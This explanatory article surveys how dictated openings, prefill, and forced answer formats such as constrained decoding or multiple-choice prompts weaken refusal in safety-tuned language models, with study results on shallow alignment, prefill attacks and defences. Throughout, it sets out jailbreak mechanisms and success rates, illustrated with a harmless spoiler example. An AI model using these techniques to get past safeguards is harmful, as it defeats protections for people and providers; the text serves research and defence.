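# Dictating what a language model must say: detailed prompts, restricted outputs and the line to jailbreaking

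## What does it mean to specify a response, and what is a restricted output?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text by continuing the text they have received. People steer these assistants with prompts, which are usually questions or instructions. Most prompts name a topic and leave the answer to the model. Others dictate part of the answer, such as its length, its first sentence or the options the model may choose from, and some dictate nearly all of its content. These instructions are a content specification. Most are ordinary: a programmer asks for a table with four columns, or a teacher asks for a quiz with three wrong answers per question. They matter for safety because developers train models to decline certain requests, and a prompt that dictates enough of the answer can change whether the model declines.

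### How a chat model writes an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, defines as units such as a word or a piece of a word. Given the conversation so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

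P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every factor after the first depends on the answer's earlier tokens. Many recent models write hidden reasoning before the visible reply, but they produce that reasoning token by token too. Mechanically, then, a refusal is a sequence of tokens that training has made likely in a given context, and any change to that context, including to the first few words of the reply, can make the refusal less likely.

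Developers first pretrain a chat model to predict a very large body of text, then train it to hold a conversation and follow instructions. Safety tuning then teaches it to decline or limit certain requests. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. Another is adversarial training, in which developers write attacks on their own model and train it to refuse them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) that human ratings can be inconsistent or systematically flawed, and that developers struggle to specify the behaviour they want precisely enough for it to hold across real uses.

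Safety tuning of this sort mostly leaves the model's knowledge in place, so a model that has learned to refuse a question may still be able to answer it. Some developers instead try to remove dangerous material from the pretraining data.

### Layers of safeguards

Developers combine training with other safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which xAI, the maker of the Grok models, lists three safeguards: safety training, system prompts (standing instructions that an operator places before the conversation), and filters on inputs and outputs for queries about weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. The reviewers scored xAI's deployment measures at 19% and found little detail on what the safety training involves.

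The filters in such a system are safety classifiers, separate models that check requests or responses and block those they classify as harmful. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for programmers, describes classifiers that check an answer while it is still appearing and can stop it partway, even if the model has been complying with the request. The programmer's software then receives a partial answer and the code "refusal", with no explanation.

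Usage rules are separate from the software. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec describes only the model, while the whole product also has usage policies, monitoring and enforcement. Bengio and colleagues call this stacking of imperfect layers defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with input and output filters, but that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

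The layers matter because a content specification works mainly on the model. An instruction to open with particular words changes what the model is likely to write next, but it has no obvious effect on a classifier that reads the finished text and does not affect a company's power to close an account. A result from a model tested without filters therefore may not hold for a product that has them.

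### Restricted output, refusal and how researchers count them

Restricted output is content that a developer has trained a model, or set up its surrounding system, not to produce. What counts as restricted depends on who made the rule. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. "Root" rules, such as the ban on detailed steps for making weapons, bind everyone. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by the instructions of the developer (in OpenAI's usage, a customer who builds an application on its models) and then those of the user. A company that sells a cooking assistant can therefore forbid it to discuss politics, and a user's instruction should not lift the ban. OpenAI's category of "restricted content" is much narrower. It covers things like hazardous information and sensitive personal data, so it would not include the cooking assistant's opinions on an election, even though those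 are restricted output.

A refusal is a response that declines the request or withholds the substance of what the user asked for. Wording is a poor guide to whether a response is a refusal, because models sometimes say they refuse and then answer anyway, or agree and then withhold the answer. So Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sorted responses by what they delivered. They sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. The models complied fully in 17% of cases and partially in 4%. In 77% they returned a message that did not deliver what the prompt requested, and in the other 2% or so a provider's filter blocked the request before any such message appeared. Compliance ranged from 8% for the small model Llama-3.1-8B to 38% for Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode. It also varied widely by topic, with models failing to comply with 95% of requests about violent crime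 but only 47% of those for specialised advice.

Over-refusal is the opposite error, the refusal of a harmless request. In one of several examples in OpenAI's Spec, a user asks for a classified ad seeking a roommate, with the condition "No parents", and the Spec marks a refusal as a violation. In another, the violation is refusing to give the office telephone number of the user's mayor. Over-refusal is the main reason a developer cannot have its model decline every prompt that dictates the model's answer. Most such prompts come from people who want a particular file format.

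Researchers who test safeguards usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge (a person or another model) counts as having produced the restricted output. This rate depends on at least three choices.

- The judge needs a standard. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, an early and influential study of attacks on safety-trained models, sorted outcomes into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, and did not score the answers for quality or accuracy. That suited their purpose, which was to study how refusals fail. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) sets a higher bar, under which a successful answer must also be relevant, detailed and accurate. The same set of responses will yield a lower rate under the second standard.
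- The tester chooses how many tries to allow. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of just under 7% per attempt would be enough to produce that figure, because 1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5. (Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from the failures, so this is only a guide to scale.)
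- The rate also needs a baseline. Wei and colleagues built their larger test set of 317 prompts only from requests that neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3, the two strongest models they tested, would answer. For those two models, a success on that set is a change from refusal to answer. On a set like the one Li and colleagues used, where models comply with about a fifth of the requests to begin with, a 25% success rate for some technique would mean very little.

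The baseline is the most important choice in studying detailed prompts. To learn what a specification does, a researcher has to compare the responses to the same request with and without it.

### A ladder of content specification

Detailed prompts differ in how much of the answer they fix. As a harmless example, suppose a publisher offers a chat companion for an invented mystery novel, *The Salt Ledger*. The companion may discuss characters, setting and themes, but its system prompt forbids it to reveal the ending, in which the bookkeeper Ines turns out to have burned the ledger herself. This ending is the restricted output, and a reader can ask for it at five levels of detail.

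1. Topic only. The reader asks how the book ends. Everything about the answer is open, including whether the companion gives one.
2. Format and length. The reader asks for the ending in two sentences, or as a bulleted list in Portuguese. *MulDimIF* (2025), a framework for testing how well models follow instructions, divides ordinary constraints on output into content, format, language and length. The reader has used the last three of those and has still left plenty of room for a refusal, which fits easily into two sentences of Portuguese.
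3. Opening words. The reader asks for a reply that starts "In the final chapter, Ines admits that". The companion can still break off and decline, but it would have to do so in the middle of a sentence that is heading somewhere else.
4. An outline or a list of options. The reader might supply headings for the companion to fill in (where the last scene takes place, who is present, what Ines confesses). Or the reader lists three suspects, A, B and C, and asks for a single letter. If the letters are the only permitted answers and none of them means "I won't say", the reader has set a forced format, an answer form that leaves no place for a refusal.
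5. The full substance. The reader pastes in the last chapter and asks for a translation, a summary or a spelling check. Such requests to rework supplied text are transformation requests. A still simpler version is to type out the ending and ask the companion to repeat it.

The levels are ordered by how much of the response the user has fixed, not by how often models comply, which only experiments can show. They can be combined freely. For example, a user can demand both an opening phrase and a word limit.

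The companion also supplies less of the secret higher up the ladder, from all of it at the bottom to none at the top. The list of suspects falls in between. A reply of "A" contains no plot, and a judge who saw only the reply would find nothing restricted in it. Yet it identifies the culprit for a reader who had no idea which of three people did it, which is about 1.6 bits of information (log₂ 3) and most of what anyone wants from the last page of a mystery. At the top of the ladder, the output may spell out the full ending without telling the reader anything new. The amount of restricted text in a response is therefore a poor measure of its uplift, the term researchers use for what a response enables a user to do beyond what their existing knowledge and tools allow.

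At the top rung, if the reader types a guess at the ending and asks the companion to correct any mistakes, the corrections reveal the secret. OpenAI's Spec has a rule for the equivalent case with hazardous material. The assistant should comply with limited requests to translate, summarise or reformat text the user has supplied, on the reasoning that someone who already has the text gains little from a new version. It should not fill in missing parts or correct dangerous instructions.

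### Asking in the prompt and setting it in the software

People typing into a chat window can only ask for what they want, however much of the response they specify, and the model may ignore the request or get it wrong. Programmers who use a model through its API (the interface that lets their software call it) have controls that act on the output more directly.

The simplest restriction is on length. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, its API reference page, lists a maximum number of tokens and "stop sequences", strings that end the answer as soon as the model produces them. The same page describes prefill, text that the programmer places at the start of the model's turn for the model to continue. In its example, the programmer asks a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun and writes the start of the reply, up to the bracket before the answer's letter. Anthropic's *Prefill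 Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide from 2025, recommended prefill for skipping preambles and enforcing formats. By late 2026, some Claude models returned an error if a programmer used prefill.

The usual tool for specifying formats and lists of options is a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields an answer must have and the values each may take. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* promises answers that match the schema "through constrained decoding", in which software lets the model emit only tokens the schema permits. A schema does not necessarily prevent refusals, though. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* warns that a model may still refuse for safety reasons and that its response will then not match the schema. It presents software's ability to detect these refusals as a benefit of the feature.

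The third and fourth rungs each come in two versions that look alike from outside. A user can ask for an opening phrase, an instruction that training can teach the model to refuse, or a programmer can prefill the phrase, and the model continues from it.

### Which of these is a jailbreak?

People commonly use "jailbreak" to mean a way of prompting that gets a model past its safeguards to a restricted output. In 2023, Wei and colleagues defined a jailbreak attack more exactly, as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a prompt P, which asks for something the model has learned to refuse, by submitting a modified prompt, P′. Their attacker works through a chat interface and cannot change the system prompt or the message history. That would exclude prefill, where the attacker writes the opening words of the model's response, but not a prompt that asks the model to begin with those words.

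The definition leaves open which modifications count. In the novel example, P is the plain question about the ending, and every higher rung is a P′. If the companion refuses the plain question but answers when the reader adds "in two sentences", that limit meets the definition as well as an elaborate deception would. So does pasting in the last chapter, because a summary of it is an on-topic response to a question about how the book ends, even though this reader already had the answer. The word "attempt" suggests that the user has some purpose, but the scoring depends only on the response. Newer formal work has the same gap. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, treats the jailbreak prompt as a transformation of a harmful prompt, T(P). It requires only that T turn one prompt into another, and it has a judge compare the response with the original request.

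This breadth is convenient for experimenters, because they can test any change of wording. It is much less useful to a company deciding whether to suspend a customer, or to a court deciding who is responsible for an output. Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is empirical and asks how much each rung of the ladder changes the rate at which models produce restricted output, compared with the plain request. The second is which rungs, if any, count as circumventing a safeguard when the user has only described in detail what the answer should look like.

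## Why does fixing the first words of an answer weaken refusal?

An opening phrase is a small part of an answer and usually contains nothing restricted. But in *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) placed a short agreeing phrase at the start of replies by Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, and the share of the same harmful requests it answered rose from 5% or less to 80% or more on each of three test sets. Much of the explanation is arithmetic, and the rest concerns what safety tuning does and doesn't change in a model.

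### The arithmetic of a fixed opening

The product of token probabilities that gives the probability of an answer can be split at any point. Call the first k tokens of the answer the opening, c, and everything after them the continuation, y:

P(c, y | x) = P(c | x) × P(y | x, c)

The first factor is the chance that the model opens with those words when it receives the prompt x. The second is the chance that it then continues in a particular way. Prefill removes the first factor. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) defines a prefill attack as one in which the attacker fixes tokens 1 to k and the model generates from token k + 1, conditioned on both the request and the fixed tokens. If safety tuning has worked mainly by making agreeing openings rare, a prefill that supplies such an opening removes most of its protection.

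An example with invented numbers for the companion to *The Salt Ledger* shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that when a reader asks plainly how the novel ends, the companion starts by agreeing 2% of the time, and the other 98% of the time it starts by refusing and keeps to it. After it starts by agreeing, it still declines 10% of the time. The reader then learns the ending with probability 0.02 × 0.90, or 1.8%. If a programmer prefills the agreeing opening without altering the model, the probability rises to 90%, which is fifty times higher.

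The publisher could retrain the companion in two ways, by making agreeing openings rarer or by making it turn back more often.

| Version of the companion | Begins to agree | Then turns back | Reveals ending, plain request | Reveals ending, opening prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 10% | 1.8% | 90% |
| Retrained on openings | 0.2% | 10% | 0.18% | 90% |
| Retrained to turn back | 2% | 95% | 0.1% | 5% |

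Tests with plain requests would show both retrained versions as large improvements, of roughly the same size. Only the last one resists prefill.

The model can also turn back to refusing at any token, so the 10% in the table builds up from many small chances. If the chance is the same at each of a hundred tokens, about 0.1% per token is enough to reach roughly 10% overall (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). Reaching 95% takes about 3% per token, thirty times as much. In real models the chance varies from token to token, but these figures give some idea of how much training has to change the model's behavior beyond the first few words.

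### Competing objectives

In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed an explanation that much of the research still uses. A prompt can set a model's safety tuning against its training to predict text and follow instructions, a conflict they called competing objectives. They suggested that a dictated opening does this in two steps. First, the model obeys the instruction to begin with certain words, because the instruction looks harmless and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. Then, because a refusal would be unlikely to follow those words in ordinary text, pretraining favours continuing without one.

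The researchers tested the idea on 32 harmful prompts based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. GPT-4 gave restricted answers to 22% of them when the prompt dictated an enthusiastic opening, 6% when the dictated opening was just "Hello!", and 3% when no opening was dictated. So the choice of words mattered more than whether the prompt dictated an opening at all. Another technique left the opening free but banned apologies, disclaimers and a list of words common in refusals. It succeeded on 25% of the prompts with GPT-4 and 16% with Claude v1.3, and both rates fell to zero when the researchers inverted the rules so that the prompt invited an apology. Both techniques act on the first factor of the split product, the first by making an agreeing opening more likely and the second by making the alternatives less likely.

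The test used few prompts, each worth about three percentage points, so 22% against 6% means seven prompts against two. The dictated opening also failed on every prompt with Claude v1.3, which suggests that training could already block this technique in 2023, at least when it was used alone. Wei and colleagues still doubted that larger models would solve the general problem, because they thought the conflict came from the training objective. The method used to train InstructGPT, GPT-4's predecessor, explicitly rewards the model for staying close to its pretrained version while it learns to be safe.

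### Safety tuning a few tokens deep

Wei and colleagues could only study commercial models from the outside. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the safety-tuned versions of two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with their base versions, which have had only pretraining. They gave both versions of each model the same harmful questions and answers and measured how much their next-token predictions differed at each token. The difference was large for the first few tokens of the answer and much smaller afterwards, so that well into a harmful answer, the tuned model was predicting nearly the same text as the base model.

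A companion experiment tested the reverse, prefilling refusals instead. On 330 harmful instructions, the Llama base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers prefilled a stock refusal phrase, that rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The base model had no safety tuning, but it had been trained on enough text to predict what tends to follow an apology. A developer can therefore make a model appear mostly safe by training it to open with one. The tuned Llama opened 96% of its responses with one of two stock phrases.

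Qi and colleagues think ordinary training methods lead models to this shortcut. People who write example answers do not write ones that start to explain a crime and then break off to refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never begins a harmful one, so training can rarely penalise what would come next. In the extreme case, the first token of a harmful answer has probability zero, and the rest of the answer has probability one given that token. The whole answer then has probability zero, so the model passes every test that begins with a plain request.

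When the researchers prefilled the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the tuned Llama continued it harmfully in 42% of cases. With forty tokens, this rose to 57%. Safety tuning mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which may also explain why it is easy to remove. Six steps of further training on 100 harmful examples raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens.

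Those models are old now, but small open models released since have the same weakness. Yang and colleagues found that a short agreeing prefill raised attack success on Qwen3.5-4B from about 1% or less to between 64% and 79%, and on the older Llama-3.1-8B from between 2% and 10% to between 54% and 65%. With 500 prefilled tokens, success across those two and Gemma 4 E4B was between 83% and 94%. (A prefill that long supplies a good part of the answer, so a high rate is less surprising there. The judge scored only the text that the model added.)

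### Openings as learned cues

If a base model continues an apology with a refusal, the effect of an opening must come partly from pretraining. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, studied this effect, mostly in mathematics, using Olmo-3-7B, whose training data is public. Prefilling a couple of tokens ending in "Okay" raised the base model's accuracy on a standard problem set from 42% to 78%, slightly above that of a version trained with reinforcement learning. The likely reason is that "Okay" opened 83% of the worked reasoning examples in a late stage of training. To test this, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model. Accuracy after an opening with "Chicken" rose from 2% to 37%.

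They then tried several openings on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble them. An apologetic opening made the base model refuse both kinds. The model gave harmful responses to 0.2% of the unsafe prompts with one form of "Okay" and to 42.4% with another that differed only in punctuation and spacing.

An opening can evidently change whether a model refuses without expressing agreement, and two similar-looking openings can have opposite effects. This fits the idea that an opening cues the model to continue in the style of whatever text that opening usually introduced in training. However, the evidence for this idea is weaker for refusal than for mathematics. Wang and colleagues did not retrain the model to test the safety result. They did compare its internal states with those for different kinds of training document, but both forms of "Okay" moved the model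 towards reasoning examples, so the comparison cannot explain why one form led to refusals and the other to compliance.

### Setting an opening, asking for one and showing examples

Prefill is an ordinary feature for programmers, but Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that an attacker could exploit the interface Anthropic offered for it. A provider can remove prefill from its own service, as Anthropic has for some Claude models, but not from an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, because whoever runs the model controls the text it continues.

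Asking a model to begin its answer with certain words has an effect only if the model obeys. Suppose the companion obeys 30% of the time and refuses otherwise. It then reveals the ending 0.30 × 0.90, or 27%, of the time, compared with 90% for the prefill. Real differences can be larger. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the same text succeeded 69% of the time as the start of Llama-3-8B's answer and 2% of the time at the end of the user's prompt.

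Users can also show a model the opening they want. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) gave four open models conversations in which an assistant had already answered many harmless and harmful requests, followed by a new harmful request. Adding the same cheerful sentence of agreement to the start of every earlier answer raised compliance with the new request by 9 to 16 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3.1-32B, did not change it in GPT-OSS-20B, and lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma-4-31B. Dai and Patel suggest that the sentence may have made Gemma more cautious or disrupted the format it normally uses when it complies, but they did not test either explanation.

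Their counts of how refusals began are more informative. In these conversations, about half of Llama's refusals (51.5%) opened with the agreeing sentence, so the model copied the opening and then declined anyway. Only 0.1% of Gemma's refusals did, although about half of its compliant answers did. Gemma seems to drop a demonstrated opening whenever it is going to refuse. That protects it only while it writes its own first words. When Yang and colleagues wrote them instead, the much smaller Gemma 4 E4B complied more than 80% of the time. Because the two Gemma models differ in size, this comparison is only suggestive.

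### Recognising harm without refusing

Prefilling an answer seems to weaken refusal even though the model still represents the request as harmful. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text), to tell harmful prompts from benign ones. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a three-word agreeing prefill cut refusals of harmful prompts from 100% to 3%. The probe's average score was 0.975 out of 1 for the harmful prompts that the model now answered, compared with 0.966 for harmful prompts without the prefill and 0.055 for benign ones. Three other small models showed the same pattern. Refusals fell somewhat less in larger models, from 98% to 24% in one with 7 billion parameters and from 100% to 15% in one with 14 billion.

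Part of this result is true by construction, as Kwon points out. The probe reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, and these models process text from left to right, so the prefill cannot affect those activations. Still, the experiment shows that the harm signal was strong before the prefill, which rules out the simplest explanation, that the model complied because it failed to detect the harm. The signal also has some influence when the prefill commits the model to less. With a prefill that only acknowledged the question, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful prompts, and the probe's scores were moderately better than chance at predicting which ones.

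Kwon then tested whether the prefill suppresses a mechanism that safety tuning built, or whether the model is simply continuing the text in front of it. The test cut the attention links that let the early part of the answer draw on the prefill. In the safety-tuned model, refusals rose from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% when Kwon removed the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt. The base model has no safety tuning to suppress, yet the same cut reduced its harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control cut left it at 64%. Most of the effect is therefore ordinary text continuation, as Wei and colleagues had proposed for their second step. Safety tuning seems to make the model slightly more likely to return to refusing once the prefill has less influence on the answer.

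The prefill's effect on refusal is also strongest early in the answer. When Kwon added the harm signal back into the activations over the prefill and roughly the next seven tokens, refusals returned in 42% of cases, about as often as when Kwon added it over the whole stretch tested. When Kwon added it only to the later half, at double strength, refusals returned in 6% of cases. The effect also depends on what the prefill says. When the prefill was an agreement to write a poem, the model produced no harmful instructions and hardly ever refused.

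At each token of the prefill, Yang and colleagues measured how far the model's activations leaned towards words such as "sorry" and "cannot" (the refusal signal) and towards words such as "illegal" and "dangerous" (the harm signal). Both signals faded, but only the refusal signal had dropped to the level normal for a harmless request by the end of the prefill. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports a signal that grows instead. Partway through a harmful answer, its method inserts the marker tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn and reads the activations there. The further the answer had gone, the more clearly those activations separated harmful from harmless text.

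These findings seem inconsistent because they come from different places in the text: the end of the prompt, the words of the prefill and a marker inserted afterwards. In all of them, a model answering a harmful request still contains information about harm, but that information no longer leads to a refusal, particularly after the first few tokens. Most of this work used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the findings may not apply to the largest models, whose developers do much more safety training.

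### Training a model to turn back

The obvious remedy is to train on the situation that ordinary safety tuning leaves out. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer h and a refusal r, and built texts in which the harmful answer runs for k tokens and the refusal then cuts in. Training minimised

−log P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ)

which raises the probability of the refusal at that point. In half the cases k was zero, the normal situation, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. The resulting texts are not coherent, since the refusal can begin in the middle of a sentence, and that is partly why neither human writers nor the model itself would have supplied them. The researchers mixed in harmless instructions with the model's original answers, so that its general behaviour would not drift.

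On Llama-2-7B, this training cut the success rates of prefills of 5 to 40 tokens from between 42% and 57% to between 3% and 5%, while the model's score on a test of general helpfulness dropped only from 51.8% to 49.5%. It also helped against attacks that use no prefill. One of these, which uses a computer search to find a string of characters that makes an agreeing opening likely, succeeded 19% of the time on one test set, down from 66%. In the table above, the training moved the model from the first row towards the last.

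Several groups have since looked for other ways to make refusal work further into an answer. According to *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), Decoupled Refusal Training also teaches a model to switch to refusing at different positions in an answer. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) applied this method to models as large as Llama-3-70B. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages and compared them with models that had standard preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Staged training suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and the 100th token, where the effect of shallow tuning has usually faded. The models trained in stages also resisted prefill better.

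How much a method protects a model depends heavily on the model. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a method designed for jailbreaks in the prompt against prefills of 5 to 25 tokens. Attack success stayed at or below 5.5% on three of five models, but the gains on the other two were less even, and the paper concludes that some models may still need training on prefills specifically. *ShallowDefend* (2026) tested attacks later in the answer by making the model commit to a refusal first and then prefilling the start of a genuine harmful reply. Training gave Llama substantial protection and Qwen3 very little. Protection declined in every model as the prefill lengthened, and the decline in Llama was gradual.

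A model that is prepared to refuse at any point in an answer may also refuse harmless requests. Yang and colleagues measured this while testing their own defence, which needs no retraining. It records the harm and refusal signals before the prefill begins, then raises the refusal signal whenever it drops too low while the model writes. The attack success rate fell to 3.8% or less for short prefills and, on three of four models, to 2.5% or less for 500-token prefills. On the fourth, Qwen3-8B, the 500-token prefills still succeeded 11.5% of the time. With the defence, Gemma 4 E4B refused 16% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 12%. In the same comparison, one version of the defence from *Any-Depth Alignment* raised Gemma's refusal rate to 60% but barely changed that of Llama-3.1-8B.

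One control experiment weakens the case for the proposed mechanism. On Gemma, pushing the activations in random directions cut attack success to 0.3%, nearly as low as restoring the refusal signal did, so any strong enough disturbance may stop the prefill from working on that model. On the other three models, between a third and a half of short-prefill attacks still succeeded after random pushes, so the direction did matter there.

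A defence that adjusts activations while the model runs works only where the operator installs it, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave it out. Safety training is harder to leave out because it changes the weights themselves, but further training can undo it. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Llama-2 to return to refusing after a harmful opening. Fine-tuning it on harmful examples still weakened its refusals, although in several cases less than it weakened the original model's.

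## What happens when the required format leaves no room to refuse?

After a prefilled opening, the model can still refuse in the rest of its answer. A forced format, such as a choice among three letters, can remove that option. Refusal becomes impossible if software enforces the format, but only less likely if the prompt merely asks for it.

### How constrained decoding deletes a refusal

Constrained decoding works one token at a time. The software reads the answer so far and works out the set S of tokens that the format still allows. It then sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. If p(v) is the model's own probability for token v at that point, the software draws the next token from

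q(v) = p(v) / Σ p(w), summing over every w in S, if v is in S

q(v) = 0, if v is not in S

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) describes how the software adds minus infinity to the raw score of each forbidden token before converting the scores into probabilities.

Suppose a reader asks the companion to *The Salt Ledger* who burned the ledger, and the software allows only the letters of the three suspects. With invented numbers, the first token might look like this:

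| First token | Model's own probability | Probability after the mask |
|---|---|---|
| "I", the start of "I can't reveal the ending" | 95% | 0% |
| "A" | 2.4% | 60% |
| "B" | 1% | 25% |
| "C" | 0.6% | 15% |
| Anything else | 1% | 0% |

The companion would have refused 95% of the time, and now it names a suspect every time, although nobody has changed the model. The ratios between the letters stay the same (A is still 2.4 times as likely as B), so the answer carries some information about what the model has learned, but not about whether it would have answered if it could have refused. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) likewise says that the guarantee covers what the decoder can emit, "not what the model prefers".

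Options longer than one token can distort the answer further. Say the software allows three names, Ines, Tomas and Vera, and the model's vocabulary splits the first into "I" and "nes". The software allows the token "I" because it could still become "Ines". The model gives "I" 95%, nearly always on the way to "I can't", and gives Tomas 2% and Vera 1%. Once the software has accepted the "I", only "nes" may follow, so the companion names Ines 97% of the time. Ines is the right culprit, so the reader learns the answer because the companion was starting to refuse. If "nes" would otherwise have followed "I" only 1% of the time, letting the model answer freely and discarding every answer outside the list would leave Ines in just 24% of the remaining answers. According to *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), the distortion happens because the mask checks whether the text so far could still become valid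 but doesn't account for how likely the model is to finish it that way.

Removing the option to answer "none of these" can cause errors in harmless work too. Developers often have a model choose which software tool to call, and *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) tested masks that restricted the model's choice to listed tool names. On one test, the mask removed formatting errors and raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 49.5% to 78.1%. On another, the reliability score of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B fell from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because the mask made the model name a tool even when none was suitable.

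Some of the difference between free and constrained answers may come from length, though. A model that can write only one token also has no space to work out its answer. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) separates the two effects by running the same prompt with 256 free tokens, with free text cut off after the first line, and with a mask on the first line. A safety experiment on masks would need the same control.

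### How current interfaces let a model refuse

The large providers make exceptions to the mask. When OpenAI launched its version in 2024, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* described a separate string for refusals. OpenAI now returns refusals in a separate field or item, outside the developer's schema. If a content filter stops the answer partway, the program gets incomplete data and a different code.

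Anthropic's *Structured outputs* states more explicitly that the refusal message takes precedence over the schema, though the developer still pays for the tokens. The same page rules out combining JSON outputs (answers in a standard data format) with prefill, so a developer cannot set both the schema and the opening words of a response. Anthropic also returns the category of policy behind a refusal, and warns that refusals arrive as successful responses, so a developer who monitors only error rates will miss them.

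Operators who run open-weight models have to provide a way for the model to refuse themselves. Common masking programs such as XGrammar and Outlines enforce whatever grammar the operator supplies. If the program is exact, every completed answer fits that grammar, so the model can refuse only if the grammar allows it, for example through an extra permitted value such as "declined" or a free-text field long enough to hold a sentence.

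A format that allows refusal helps only if the model uses that option. OpenAI warns that its models always try to fit the schema and may invent content when the input is unrelated to it. It advises developers to state in the prompt what the model should return in that case. The advice concerns unrelated inputs, not dangerous ones, but the model has the same tendency to fill in the schema with both, even when no software blocks a refusal.

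### A multiple-choice question with only harmful answers

In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured that pull on harmful requests. They wrote 300 how-to questions in Chinese, 60 on each of five subjects (public disorder, deceiving institutions, violence, property crime and fraud, and invasion of privacy), and had them translated into English. Each question came with four plausible answers, all harmful and none a refusal. Chen and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 study by Góral and colleagues, in which the harmful options did not answer the question and models mostly refused.

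They put every question to 14 models in seven formats. One model, Qwen3-8B, ran both with and without its reasoning mode, making 15 settings. The formats were set only by the prompt, so a model could always have declined in its own words.

Chen and colleagues used two measures of success. The broader one counts a response that gives harmful help or that substantively picks, prefers or justifies a harmful option, but not a bare letter. The severe rate also requires workable steps or information that makes the harm substantially easier to carry out. GPT-4o judged the responses, and for the broader measure it did so under three differently worded instructions, with the researchers settling any disagreements. Averaged over the 15 settings, the severe rates were:

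| Format | What the prompt contains or asks for | Severe rate, Chinese | Severe rate, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | The open question | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| F2 | The question and four options | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| F3 | A label calling it multiple choice | 20.7% | 23.7% |
| F4 | An instruction to pick the likeliest option | 35.4% | 33.4% |
| F5 | A choice and detailed reasons | 53.4% | 51.7% |
| F6 | A choice, reasons and the specific process | 33.4% | 47.6% |
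| F7 | All of that, plus a better method if there is one | 31.6% | 44.1% |

More than 90% of the F5 responses that counted as successes on the broader measure were also severe, so the rise to F5 does not just reflect models choosing an option. A model that explained why an option was the likeliest usually also explained how to do it.

Results varied greatly between models, which the averages don't show. On the broader measure, in English, GPT-5 rose from 0.7% on the open question to 4.3% at F5 (from 2 questions to 13), and Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 0.7% to 4.7%. GPT-4o reached 34.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 74.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2 96.7%, up from only 1.3% on the open question in DeepSeek's case. Mistral-7B reached 88.7%, but it had already answered 46% of the open questions, so the format changed its behaviour much less than DeepSeek's.

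### Why compliance falls when the prompt asks for more

It seems odd that a more demanding prompt should get less compliance. Chen and colleagues explain the whole pattern as a competition between following instructions and avoiding harm, much as Wei and colleagues did for dictated openings. They predicted that models might shift back towards refusal after F5, but they did not test a mechanism.

Given where the drop happens, the most likely explanation is that F5 still resembles an exam question, while F6, by asking for the process, restores the how-to request that safety training taught the model to refuse. In Chinese, the broader success rate fell by 21.4 percentage points when the prompt first asked for the process, and by only another 2.4 when it also asked for a better method. The remaining successes were no milder, with about 95% rated severe at both F5 and F6.

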